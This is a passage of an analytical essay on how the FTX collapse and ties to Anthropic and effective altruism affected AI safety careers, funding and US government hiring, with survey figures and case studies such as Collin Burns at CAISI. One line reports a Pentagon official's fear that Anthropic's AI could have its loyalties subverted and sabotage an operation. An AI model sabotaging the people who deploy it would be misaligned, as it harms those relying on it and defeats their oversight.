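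An organisation with only eight vacancies would fill them all both before and after the scandal, but afterwards it would have fewer candidates to choose from, so the quality of its staff would suffer. Where there are already more jobs than suitable people, as with senior safety posts, having fewer candidates would leave more jobs unfilled.

### Alignment, evaluation and policy jobs

The three kinds of AI safety work probably differ most at the offer stage, because their employers rely on public trust to different degrees. Suppose applications and acceptances fall by 10% in all three, while offers stay the same for alignment researchers, fall by 20% for evaluators and fall by 40% for policy staff. These figures are also invented, and the argument about public trust supports only the order of the three changes in offers.

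| Job | Hires per 100 candidates (normally 15) | Loss | Extra candidates needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | 12.2 | 19% | 23% |
| Evaluation | 9.7 | 35% | 54% |
| Policy | 7.3 | 51% | 106% |

Alignment researchers should suffer least from employers' doubts, since other people can check their results. They also have the best alternatives, because the skills needed to train a model to behave well are close to those needed to make it more capable, and AI companies are hiring for capabilities work as fast as they can. An alignment researcher who grows tired of explaining a former employer can therefore leave the field without taking a pay cut, and perhaps without changing employer. For this group, the greater risk is that people won't apply for safety jobs or won't accept offers.

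Replacing the people who leave might be easier than it looks in some respects. SignalFire (2026) finds that the technology industry has more experienced candidates for each opening than at any time in the past decade, and a good engineer can learn to run safety experiments. Learning to choose which experiments are worth running takes longer. The supply of people who can do this may also shrink, because the largest technology companies now hire about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, which leaves fewer people to become senior engineers in the 2030s. Safety fellowships make up for some of this, provided there are enough experienced researchers to supervise the fellows.

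Evaluators depend much more on trust, so a scandal in their own organisation would put them in a position like Andersen's managers. A company would struggle to reassure the public about a new model by citing tests from people whose last employer had falsified its results. A scandal about a donor should do less damage, unless the donor also had a stake in the companies being tested.

Evaluators have good alternatives, though some would weaken outside scrutiny. An evaluator who leaves a non-profit for an AI company's internal testing team stays in the field, but one fewer person is checking that company from outside. The three specialist organisations have only about 100 staff in total, so finding ten experienced evaluators instead of a planned 15 would leave a gap equal to about 5% of their staff.

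After a testing scandal, a government might also forbid evaluators to join companies whose models they had recently tested. There would be good reasons for such a rule, but it could make the work less attractive, because many evaluators may see a few years at a non-profit or a government institute as a step towards a job at an AI company, or the reverse. The rule would apply even to evaluators at organisations that had done nothing wrong, just as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applied to Andersen's competitors in accounting.

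Policy staff rely on trust the most, and they often need it from politicians who have no time or wish to look into a candidate's past. This is the case in the hiring model where the expected harm from other people's disapproval can outweigh anything a background check might find. A specialist in American AI legislation whom employers turn down for this reason can join a law firm, a trade association or a company's government affairs office, but may have to work on other issues or argue against policies they support.

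Graduates who can write a policy brief are easy to find, so teams would soon fill junior posts. A senior adviser is harder to replace because much of their value lies in relationships. For example, a committee's staff may trust an adviser's summaries because past ones were fair, and a successor can't inherit that trust.

Some of the lost policy staff might come back, since a new administration or committee chair can restore access that a scandal or political quarrel had cut off. An adviser who returned after four years would still have a reputation for fairness among those who remembered it, but many of the officials would have left their posts, and the models and laws would have changed.

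## The FTX collapse and the careers of people it funded

The collapse of FTX is the clearest case so far of a fraud harming people in AI safety who had no part in it. Grantees lost funding and worried that they would have to return money they had already spent. Outsiders thought less of people with ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, and some effective altruists lost trust in their own movement. Of these effects, only the damage to reputation is stigma by association, and it is the hardest to find in the data.

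### The bankruptcy and the resignations

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research, which had secretly taken billions of dollars in customer deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November 2022, FTX couldn't pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

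The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before the bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded the grants. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

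They left both because they had no money left to grant and because they had lost faith in FTX. The lack of money would have forced them to leave even if they had still trusted FTX. The statement doesn't mention any fear for their own careers.

### What the fund had paid for

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022. The *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had already made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for artificial intelligence. They were worth about $20 million, so AI received 29% of the grants and investments but only 15% of the money. The team expected to make another $25 million of grants soon, across all causes.

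If a year of one person's work cost $100,000, the $20 million in AI grants would have paid for at most 200 years of work, when the whole field had about 400 people. That is an upper limit because some of the money went on prizes, computing and product development. One of the larger grants was $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Another was $1.5 million for a mathematics professor at Cornell and his students and collaborators to work on alignment theory.

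Most people linked to the fund had received far less. These figures cover all causes, and the averages are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Size of grant | Number | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $50,000 | 119 | $2 million | About $17,000 |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 | $20 million | About $196,000 |
| $500,000 or more | 41 | $109 million | About $2.7 million |

Many of the small grants paid for the early steps of a career. More than 20 students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mainly in AI safety. The fund also made over 30 grants for training or changing careers, including $42,600 for one person's salary and computing costs in alignment research. Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students. A student who took the course could therefore have a link to FTX without having applied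 to it.

The fund distributed money in a way that linked more people to FTX. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and asked them to find promising people. The fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through this route, which means many grantees would have known their regrantor much better than anyone at FTX. The regrantors were linked to FTX too, including the majority who hadn't yet recommended a grant.

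### Lost grants

A lost grant is displacement, and it can do lasting damage if the grantee turned down other work to accept it. Beckstead and colleagues describe a law student who had an offer from a law firm when a regrantor proposed funding research on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for the student to choose the research. The team was justifiably proud of bringing a talented person into the field. But anyone who turned down a job for a promised grant might have found in November that the grant was gone and the job had been filled.

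The collapse also made it harder to get money elsewhere. In 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate fund that makes many small grants for AI safety, received 824 applications and made 350 grants, or 42 for every 100 applications. In August 2023, it was projected to receive 1,045 applications and make 272 grants that year, or 26 for every 100.

A former FTX grantee rejected by another funder in 2023 might easily have blamed the FTX name on their CV, even though the odds there had worsened for all applicants. The FTX collapse was part of the reason, since it removed a large funder and sent its grantees to the others, but fast-growing interest in AI would have brought in more applicants anyway.

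After the collapse, people in the movement set up emergency funding and a job-matching service for affected grantees.

### Fear of clawback

A clawback is a legal demand by a bankrupt company's estate for the return of money the company paid out before it failed. American law lets an estate seek the return of some payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy, even from recipients who knew nothing about wrongdoing. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX went bankrupt, so all its grants fell within that period.

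Suppose a researcher received $40,000 in August 2022 for a year's work and had spent $10,000 by November. If they carried on and the estate later demanded the whole grant, they would owe $40,000 with nothing left to pay it. If they stopped immediately, they could return $30,000 and would need to find only the other $10,000, but they would lose nine months of research even if the estate never contacted them.

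A grantee with savings or a salaried partner could afford to spend the grant and risk having to repay it, while a student probably couldn't. An estate may not think it worthwhile to pursue someone for $5,000, but the student had no way to know that in November 2022. Some organisations later settled with the estate, but by then individual grantees had already had to decide whether to keep spending.

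Fear of clawback can push a grantee out of AI safety even if nobody thinks badly of them. Publicly stating that they are innocent wouldn't help, because the estate doesn't need to show that they did anything wrong to recover the money.

### Loss of trust in the movement

The best evidence on how effective altruists reacted comes from Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, a survey of 1,312 people in December 2022. On a ten-point scale, their satisfaction with the movement was 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. Thirty-one per cent had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures.

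People were more worried about the movement's institutions than its ideas. Because of the crisis, 58% had concerns about the movement's central organisations and 48% had concerns about the leaders of those organisations, but only 25% had new doubts about the movement's principles. People who stop believing the ideas have less reason to stay in AI safety, but those who doubt only the leaders can keep working in the field, perhaps for an employer with no connection to the movement.

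People who prioritised long-term risks, including AI, were less concerned than those who favoured causes such as global poverty, and less likely to say they would distance themselves from the movement. AI safety may therefore have lost fewer people to disillusionment than the averages suggest, at least among those still willing to answer a survey.

Rethink Priorities notes that the people most upset by the crisis might have been especially keen to respond to its survey, or might already have left the movement. Most respondents were moderately or highly involved, so the survey probably provides little evidence about students who attended a couple of meetings and stopped coming after reading about the fraud.

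Later surveys show that satisfaction fell modestly after the collapse and had nearly recovered by 2024. *EA Survey 2022* reports an average of 7.16 out of ten in 2022, and 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse, compared with 7.26 in 2020. A smaller survey of 398 people around the end of 2023 found an average of 6.77. By 2024 the average was back to 7.11.

But the number of people answering the main survey fell from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024, and average satisfaction can rise just because unhappy people leave. If 100 people have an average satisfaction of 7.0 and ten who gave a score of 4 leave, the average among the other 90 rises to 7.3, although none of them is happier. Nobody knows how many of the missing respondents had left the movement and how many just didn't fill in the survey.

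In the survey at the end of 2023, about 4% of respondents, roughly 17 people, said they had stopped working on any effective altruism project. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to counting departures, but it doesn't isolate AI safety work or give people's reasons. FTX was also only one of several things troubling respondents. Among those who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, while 22% named the way the movement chooses its causes.

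### Damage to reputation

In the December 2022 survey, 38% of respondents said the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism. Some were probably embarrassed by the movement and others afraid of what people would think. A year later, 31% of the 398 people in the smaller survey said they had stopped using the term "EA" while still promoting the movement's ideas or projects. That looks more like fear of stigma than embarrassment, though people can also drop a name because they dislike others who use it.

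A job candidate loses little by not mentioning effective altruism to an employer who has never heard of it, and most Americans haven't. For *Wave 2 of Pulse*, Elsey and Moss (2025) surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. After checking whether people could explain the term, Elsey and Moss estimated that only 1–2% really knew what effective altruism was. An earlier survey, *Pulse 2024*, found no reliable sign that awareness had risen since the FTX crash.

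Of the few respondents who knew about effective altruism, 65–70% had a positive view of it and 20–28% had a negative one. Those who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.5, against 5.5 among those who hadn't. This gap is the most direct sign of reputational damage in the polling, but it comes from only about 56 to 112 people (1–2% of 5,600). It also doesn't show that learning about FTX changed anyone's mind. Elsey pointed out that some critics may have heard of effective altruism only through the scandal.

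Public ignorance protects an innocent affiliate only if the people who matter to their career share it. Awareness was higher among richer and more educated people, and highest among those who had attended leading universities. Employers, donors and government officials are more likely than the average American to belong to these groups. In the hiring model, the damage to the hirer's reputation depends on what these people think, and a national poll includes too few of them to measure their views.

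The press has also continued to mention the connection. When OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, several articles about effective altruism's part in the dispute brought up Bankman-Fried, whom a jury had convicted earlier that month. Readers who first learned of the movement from AI news could therefore learn about the fraud in the same article. The effect may be weakening, though, as 16% of Americans in the 2025 poll had heard of FTX, three percentage points lower than in the previous year.

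### What people at FTX and Alameda knew

Some of the hostility came from a suspicion that people should have known. Commenting on the resignation statement, one critic claimed that complaints about how Bankman-Fried ran Alameda had circulated among the movement's leaders for years, and that some members of the Future Fund had heard them. The critic did not accuse the fund's team of knowing about any fraud.

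Two people who had left Alameda in 2018 replied. One thought the critic had exaggerated the dispute that led a group of staff to leave. The other thought the account was broadly right and said Bankman-Fried had shown a flagrant disregard for legal safeguards, but also remembered liking him at first and making excuses for him during the first month or two. If someone who worked beside him took that long to become suspicious, a student with a $5,000 grant had little chance of detecting the fraud.

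In the hiring model, candidates are either guilty or innocent. Under this argument, there is also a third group, people who did nothing wrong but might have asked more questions. A background check can establish that someone didn't take part in a fraud, but it can't easily establish how seriously they should have taken a rumour. This doubt affects senior people more, because they had more chance to hear the rumours and more power to act on them. It could be especially awkward for a candidate for an evaluation role, whose job would be to notice problems that other people had missed.

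One of the former employees posted anonymously and suspected that others were keeping quiet for fear of being caught up in the scandal. This person hoped to write more under a real name once the scandal had died down. The post is first-hand evidence that people avoided associating themselves with FTX in public, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a job because of the scandal. Both of these former employees had left four years before the collapse, so they are more like the executives in the Groysberg study, who had left before the misconduct, than like the staff who lost their jobs in November 2022.

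### Donors and newcomers

EA Funds collects money from individual donors and passes it on as grants. From its start in 2017 until December 2022, the first full month after FTX collapsed, it had more donors every month than in the same month a year earlier. In early 2023 it had about 10% fewer donors than a year before, and by September about 20% fewer.

The usual year-end rise in donors also almost disappeared. December had an average of 36% more donors than November in the previous five years, but only 6% more in 2022. Fewer people pledged to give regularly through Giving What We Can in 2023, and estimates of the fall in new pledges range from 44% to about 70%, depending on the months compared.

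The timing strongly suggests that the FTX collapse caused much of the fall in donations, but it doesn't show which of the collapse's effects was responsible. Donors may have lost trust in the movement or been embarrassed by it. Some may also have had less to give, since the prices of cryptocurrencies and technology shares had fallen sharply during 2022. Lower donations affect careers by leaving less money for the small grants that displaced researchers would have applied for.

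Figures that the Centre for Effective Altruism collected from 14 projects in August 2023 looked more encouraging. They included projections for the rest of the year and grouped activities by how committed participants were.

| Stage | Examples | Growth in 2022 | Projected growth in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | Newsletters, website visits | 73% | 30% |
| Middle | Job-board clicks, forum use | 53% | 68% |
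| Late | Conferences, grant applications, careers advice | 61% | 8% |

The slowdown was greatest at the late stage, where people are closest to changing jobs. But conferences and careers advisers can take only as many people as their budgets and staff allow, so lower attendance may mean there were fewer places. Clicks on vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, were on course to rise by 89%, almost as fast as the year before, so people were evidently still looking for this kind of work.

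Later figures from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) suggest that the harm lasted about two years. In February 2026, CEA reported that engagement with its programmes had fallen moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grown by 20–25% in 2025. It estimated that the number of people making what it considers a significant contribution, judged mostly by their jobs, had risen from about 2,250 to 2,700. The movement's main newsletter had nearly 64,000 subscribers, up from about 59,500 at the end of 2022.

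The centre has an interest in reporting growth, but it also published the earlier declines. In November 2026 its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP, "We're on an up right now", citing attendance at a conference in New York the month before, according to eNCA. The new subscribers and conference attendees may not be the people who left after FTX, so a movement could return to its old size and still have lost many of its more experienced members.

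### The later careers of the fund's staff

The people who ran the Future Fund stayed in public life. Nick Beckstead worked on AI policy at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, then co-founded the Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety legislation. Avital Balwit joined Anthropic and became chief of staff to its chief executive. Ketan Ramakrishnan became a law professor at Yale and has written about legal liability for harm caused by AI.

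After FTX collapsed, Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information, which he disputed. He then published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays about the approach of superhuman AI, and started an investment firm. He lost his job in the field over a dispute unrelated to FTX, so comparing only his jobs in 2022 and 2025 might wrongly suggest that the collapse drove him out of AI safety.

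These four careers show that a close, public link to FTX did not shut people out of AI safety. Working for Anthropic's chief executive or asking legislators to pass a bill requires a lot of trust. But a list of jobs doesn't show whether any of the four would have had better prospects without FTX, or would have wanted the same jobs anyway.

Four people are also too few to say much about the rest. Suppose 30% of the people the fund employed or supported struggled to find comparable work afterwards. A random sample of four from the whole group would still have a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of including no one who had struggled.

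These four are far from a random sample. Beckstead had years of experience at Open Philanthropy, and the fund's staff had worked with many of the people who might later hire them. They are also easy to trace because they did well. A student who took a summer grant, got no reply to three job applications and went to work for a bank would leave no public record connecting that choice with FTX. Among scientists who had worked with a fraudster, the least-known collaborators lost the most citations. If the same was true after FTX, the careers that are easiest to trace suffered least.

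### The 2023 surge of interest in AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Over the following year, far more people became interested in the risks of AI. In August 2023, Google searches about existential risk from advanced AI were projected to rise by 269% that year, while searches for effective altruism were projected to fall by 21%. Any effect of the scandal on the AI safety workforce therefore coincided with the largest increase in public interest the field had ever had.

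The AI safety workforce grew from about 400 people in 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025, or roughly 40% a year. The FTX collapse didn't stop the field from growing, but the field could still be substantially smaller than it would have been without the scandal. If the workforce would otherwise have grown by 45% a year, it would have reached about 1,220, or 120 more people. The headcount alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened, because nobody knows how fast the field would have grown without the scandal.

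The surge may also have made stigma less damaging. Before 2023, people who wanted to work on AI safety depended heavily on effective altruist donors and organisations. Afterwards, AI companies and governments were hiring too, so a newcomer could join the field without meeting an effective altruist. Someone looking for the same work in a shrinking field might have had a much harder time.

Current evidence clearly shows that the FTX collapse displaced people, reduced trust, and made many effective altruists less willing to use the name. Some of the experienced people who lost money or hid their ties probably chose other work as a result, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate how many. Anyone who claims the scandal drained AI safety of talent would have to explain why the field nearly tripled in size.

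A better study could match people who received the Future Fund's smaller AI grants with people funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, which made 350 grants in 2022, many of them to the same sort of people. Both groups lived through the same boom in AI, so the boom couldn't explain a difference between their later careers. Limiting the comparison to people who had received their whole grant before November 2022 would remove much of the effect of lost money. Fear of clawback and any differences in how the two funds chose people could still affect the results. The researcher would have to leave out everyone who had taken money from both funds, and ask the rest which jobs they had applied for and which they had avoided.

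## Ties to Anthropic and effective altruism in US government AI work

Taking money from FTX linked people to a proven fraud, but in Washington, links to Anthropic and effective altruism have counted against people even when no crime was involved. The most prominent case is Collin Burns. The Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI in April 2026, and he was out after four days.

### Collin Burns and the top job at CAISI

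Burns had worked on alignment at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials asked him to resign out of concern over Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's summary of that report, officials removed him after the White House realised that he used to work there.

The Commerce Department gave a different account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Burns, then selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

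Both accounts could be true, since the department may have chosen someone else because the White House objected to Burns. The department's statement gave no reason for the change. When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation. In April, a spokesman had presented Fall as the next director and praised his scientific leadership without mentioning a time limit. If the appointment was always temporary, the department replaced Burns, its first choice, with a temporary director, which is odd if it had simply found someone better. That doesn't prove the Post's explanation, because Burns might have had a problem in vetting, or the White House might have wanted its own candidate.

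In the hiring model, the Post's version is a case where r alone determines the outcome. Commerce had already judged Burns the best candidate, and neither account includes an allegation of misconduct that a background check could have cleared. His job at Anthropic was on his LinkedIn profile, and the officials who picked him presumably knew about it. The objection reportedly came from the White House, which a government department can't easily ignore.

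Some later coverage treated the reason for his removal as settled. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes it to his Anthropic ties and omits the department's version. For an Anthropic researcher considering a government job, the true reason may hardly matter. They would have to leave a well-paid post for one that might last less than a week. If they stayed at Anthropic, the government would go without an experienced evaluator.

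Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. NDTV reported that he left CAISI after three months and that the administration didn't disclose why. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting head. Raman is an engineer whose research has covered atomic force microscopy and human biomechanics (ANSI, 2026). The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November Raman was still doing both jobs.

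By then the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes conditions that would make recruiting hard. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some staff have left, and it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Burns affair can't explain all of this, but a permanent director might have helped the centre keep its staff, who numbered only about ten in the September 2025 count.

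### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's quarrel with the administration started as a contract negotiation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, and the company insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. PBS reported that the Pentagon got six months to phase them out. On 5 March the Pentagon formally labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which keeps its products out of defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

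This was a conflict over policy, not a finding of wrongdoing. Anthropic had refused contract terms that its customer wanted. The label applies to the company's products and doesn't cover former employees. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, attributed the label to a fear that someone could subvert the loyalties of Anthropic's AI and cause sabotage during an operation. Burns was a researcher, and neither account of his removal describes him as taking part in the negotiations.

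Not every agency was avoiding Anthropic. In the week that Burns lost the job, Mitchell noted an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had released to only about 40 organisations. The use of Anthropic's most sensitive product by one part of the government can be reconciled with another part's reported refusal to accept its former employee. An agency can test a model before using it, but CAISI's director would be in charge of testing such models, so an official could reasonably ask whether Burns should judge his former employer's work. That would be a concern about a conflict of interest, and it would apply even if Anthropic and the Pentagon had been on excellent terms.

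### Paul Christiano and the Horizon fellows

Suspicion of people with these ties predates the quarrel with Anthropic and isn't confined to Republicans. In March 2024, under President Biden, the technology site VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The staff feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the organisation whose evaluation team became METR.

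The Commerce Department appointed Christiano anyway. BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him as head of AI safety, one of seven people in the institute's leadership. His technical standing probably helped, as did the support of the officials above him, which Burns reportedly lacked. The objection was similar in both cases, but it came from junior staff in 2024 and from the White House in 2026, which may explain why Christiano was able to start his job and Burns lost the one at issue in 2026.

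The staff had some reason to worry. Their agency's measurements matter only if companies of all kinds trust them, and the staff may have expected Christiano to steer the institute towards distant catastrophes and away from problems they already worked on. A manager could address this disagreement about priorities by looking at the candidate's plans for the institute, without asking which movement the candidate belonged to.

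The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's fellows were working on AI for influential legislators and that its main funder was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Critics told Politico that this network was steering attention towards speculative dangers and rules that could favour the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder. Open Philanthropy had reportedly given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also mentions the grant.

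A donor who pays the salary of a legislator's adviser may well gain influence, and the public has reason to want to know about the arrangement. But scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, so the practice was not new. Fellows are in an awkward position because they didn't choose the donor and may disagree with its views on AI. If a fellow later applies for a permanent job on a committee, Politico's description of the network could be the first thing the employer reads.

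### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Several well-known people in the industry had called for slower AI development, and Trump dismissed the fears behind those calls as a hoax. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said groups linked to effective altruism were part of what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who treated a company's position in a contract negotiation as evidence against the whole movement and accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" aimed at forcing the military into submission.

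A memo attacking effective altruism was circulating in the White House by the last week of September. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Scoop* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of caring more about foreigners, shrimp and possible machine minds than about American families. He or she named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the network's builders, and noted that Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy that worked on AI safety. Both Amodeis have publicly distanced themselves from effective altruism.

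Much of the memo relies on juxtaposition. Its author listed veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds without directly tying them to Dario Amodei, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried without linking him to those issues. A reader could still think less of Anthropic's staff through the automatic association that Reeder and Pryor describe.

The campaign doesn't seem to have changed many minds among the public. Forlini notes that anti-AI sentiment appeared to grow after it began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But few Americans know what effective altruism is, so most voters had no opinion of it for the campaign to change. Careers in government depend on far fewer people. According to Curi and Caputo, the memo's author had Trump in mind as the reader. In the hiring model, r for a federal appointment may depend on what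 a few dozen people around the president think, and those people were passing the memo around.

Some of the criticism of Anthropic already extends to its employees. Curi and Caputo report that the White House and its allies think the company has too many Biden-era liberals, Democrats and "strange Californians" on its staff. That judgment covers thousands of people, including some who vote Republican and many who have never taken part in a policy debate.

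A new administration might not end the hostility completely. Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor who called effective altruists' beliefs crazy and dangerous. The donor had invested in an AI company and so could lose money from regulation, but other Democrats may share the view.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had been training large models at Anthropic and OpenAI, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote in his resignation post that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day. More than 20 members of Congress called for action. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, called the post a psychological operation.

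Critics who suspected Coxon's motives soon turned to his past. On 10 September, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, at first took the resignation at face value. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) concluded that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological group before joining either company, and had timed the announcement with that group's support. He accepted that Coxon was technically strong and seemed to mean what he wrote.

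Coxon's financial interests, the usual reason to doubt a departing employee, are a reason to believe him. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned OpenAI shares, which would probably lose value if Congress slowed down the whole industry but might gain if only Anthropic suffered.

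Whether Coxon's affiliations matter depends on which of his claims is in question. One claim was about what people at the AI companies believe. Two current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly backed parts of it (Fortune, 2026). Coxon's past doesn't affect how reliable Hubinger is about his own beliefs.

Goertzel has a point about the more important claim, that the danger is real. If Coxon was already worried about extinction before he worked on large models, his resignation is weaker evidence that something inside the companies would alarm a neutral observer. But his earlier worry isn't evidence that the danger is small, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take jobs where they can study it, just as people who worry about disease are more likely to become doctors. If every earlier tie to the movement disqualified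 a witness, almost nobody with inside knowledge and a long-standing interest in AI safety could testify about the danger.

*INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student-run Stanford Review, applies the same reasoning to people further from the resignation. It argues that effective altruists exploited Coxon's departure and two other events to win support for a slowdown. One of the other events was an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July. Guidelight AI Standards helped to organise the letter, and Wang found that one of its leaders, Page Hedley, had a forum account dating from 2015, gave a conference talk in 2016 and was a director at the funder Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. He adds that Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund.

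The Future Fund closed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley joined Longview. His connection with FTX is that he worked for an organisation that had once taken its money. An article that traces a chain of links can make a remote tie like this look as strong as a close one. The chain also does little to explain why 1,300 other people signed.

### Signs of an effect on jobs

Burns lost the CAISI post five months before the September campaign, so the campaign can't have caused that. Reporting on the campaign describes posts, interviews and a memo. Showing that any of this changed who gets a federal job, a security clearance or a fellowship would take different evidence, much of which would be hard for outsiders to see.

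The government's published criteria for security clearances cover matters such as foreign influence, debt and criminal conduct, but not membership in a charitable movement. However, an agency has to sponsor a candidate before an investigation can start. If an official is nervous about sponsoring someone who once worked at Anthropic and decides not to, that person has no refusal to appeal or show to a reporter. The candidate may believe that the post went to someone better, and that may be true.

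Fellowships should be easier to study, because host offices are public. A researcher could compare how many Republican and Democratic offices took fellows funded by Coefficient before and after September 2026, and do the same for fellows funded by scientific societies. If the number of Republican offices fell only for Coefficient's fellows, that would suggest stigma. For federal jobs, the best comparison might be between applicants from Anthropic and applicants from Google DeepMind, who have similar skills but whose company had no public fight with the Pentagon.

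Any such effect would probably differ between Congress and the executive branch. Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan concern, and the members of Congress who responded to Coxon's post needed staff who could explain it to them. A worried senator might want to hire someone the White House wouldn't consider. Evaluators would have a harder time finding an alternative to the executive branch, because congressional offices don't test models.

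### The case that these ties create conflicts of interest

Many people who object to these ties argue, without accusing anyone of guilt, that AI safety is so small and so dependent on a few donors and companies that its members can't judge one another fairly. Ian Duncan makes this argument in an essay on the rationalists, an online community that overlaps with effective altruism. 虎嗅网 published a Chinese translation of the essay as *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026). According to the site's summary, the evaluators and the people they evaluate belong to one core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances, with no rules against friends evaluating each other. A circle of that size would be less than 5% of the field, but it could include many of the people in charge.

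The funding is stronger evidence for the argument than the friendships are. Coefficient Giving provides most of the field's philanthropic money, and a former head of the organisation is married to Anthropic's president. An evaluator at a non-profit might depend on a Coefficient grant, have friends at Anthropic and hope to work there one day. If a test of Claude gave an ambiguous result, this person would have several reasons to interpret it in Claude's favour. They could do so without anyone asking, and may not notice the bias.

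Critics disagree about the direction of the bias. Some think people in the field are too lenient toward companies where their friends work. Others, including Sacks, think people in the field exaggerate the danger, because alarm attracts donations and leads to regulation that established companies can survive more easily than their competitors. Both complaints can be right, since an evaluator could be too lenient about one company's model and too pessimistic about AI in general. Neither is evidence that a particular evaluator has misreported a test.

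Wang's article contains a stronger example of a conflict than Hedley's forum account does. It reports that Anthropic ranks first among contributors to the campaign of Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and second for Ted Lieu, a Democrat. Both introduced AI bills on 23 July. US law bars companies from giving directly to federal candidates, so such rankings are based on donations from a company's employees and its political committee. Still, the money is current and goes to people who are writing rules for the industry. Anyone can look up the amounts and compare them with the legislators' actions.

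Someone has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from a decision they are about to make. Guilt by association requires only a link, even if the person has no decision to make and nothing to gain. The difference matters because a person can usually end a conflict of interest but can't change where they have worked in the past.

### Disclosure, recusal and selling shares

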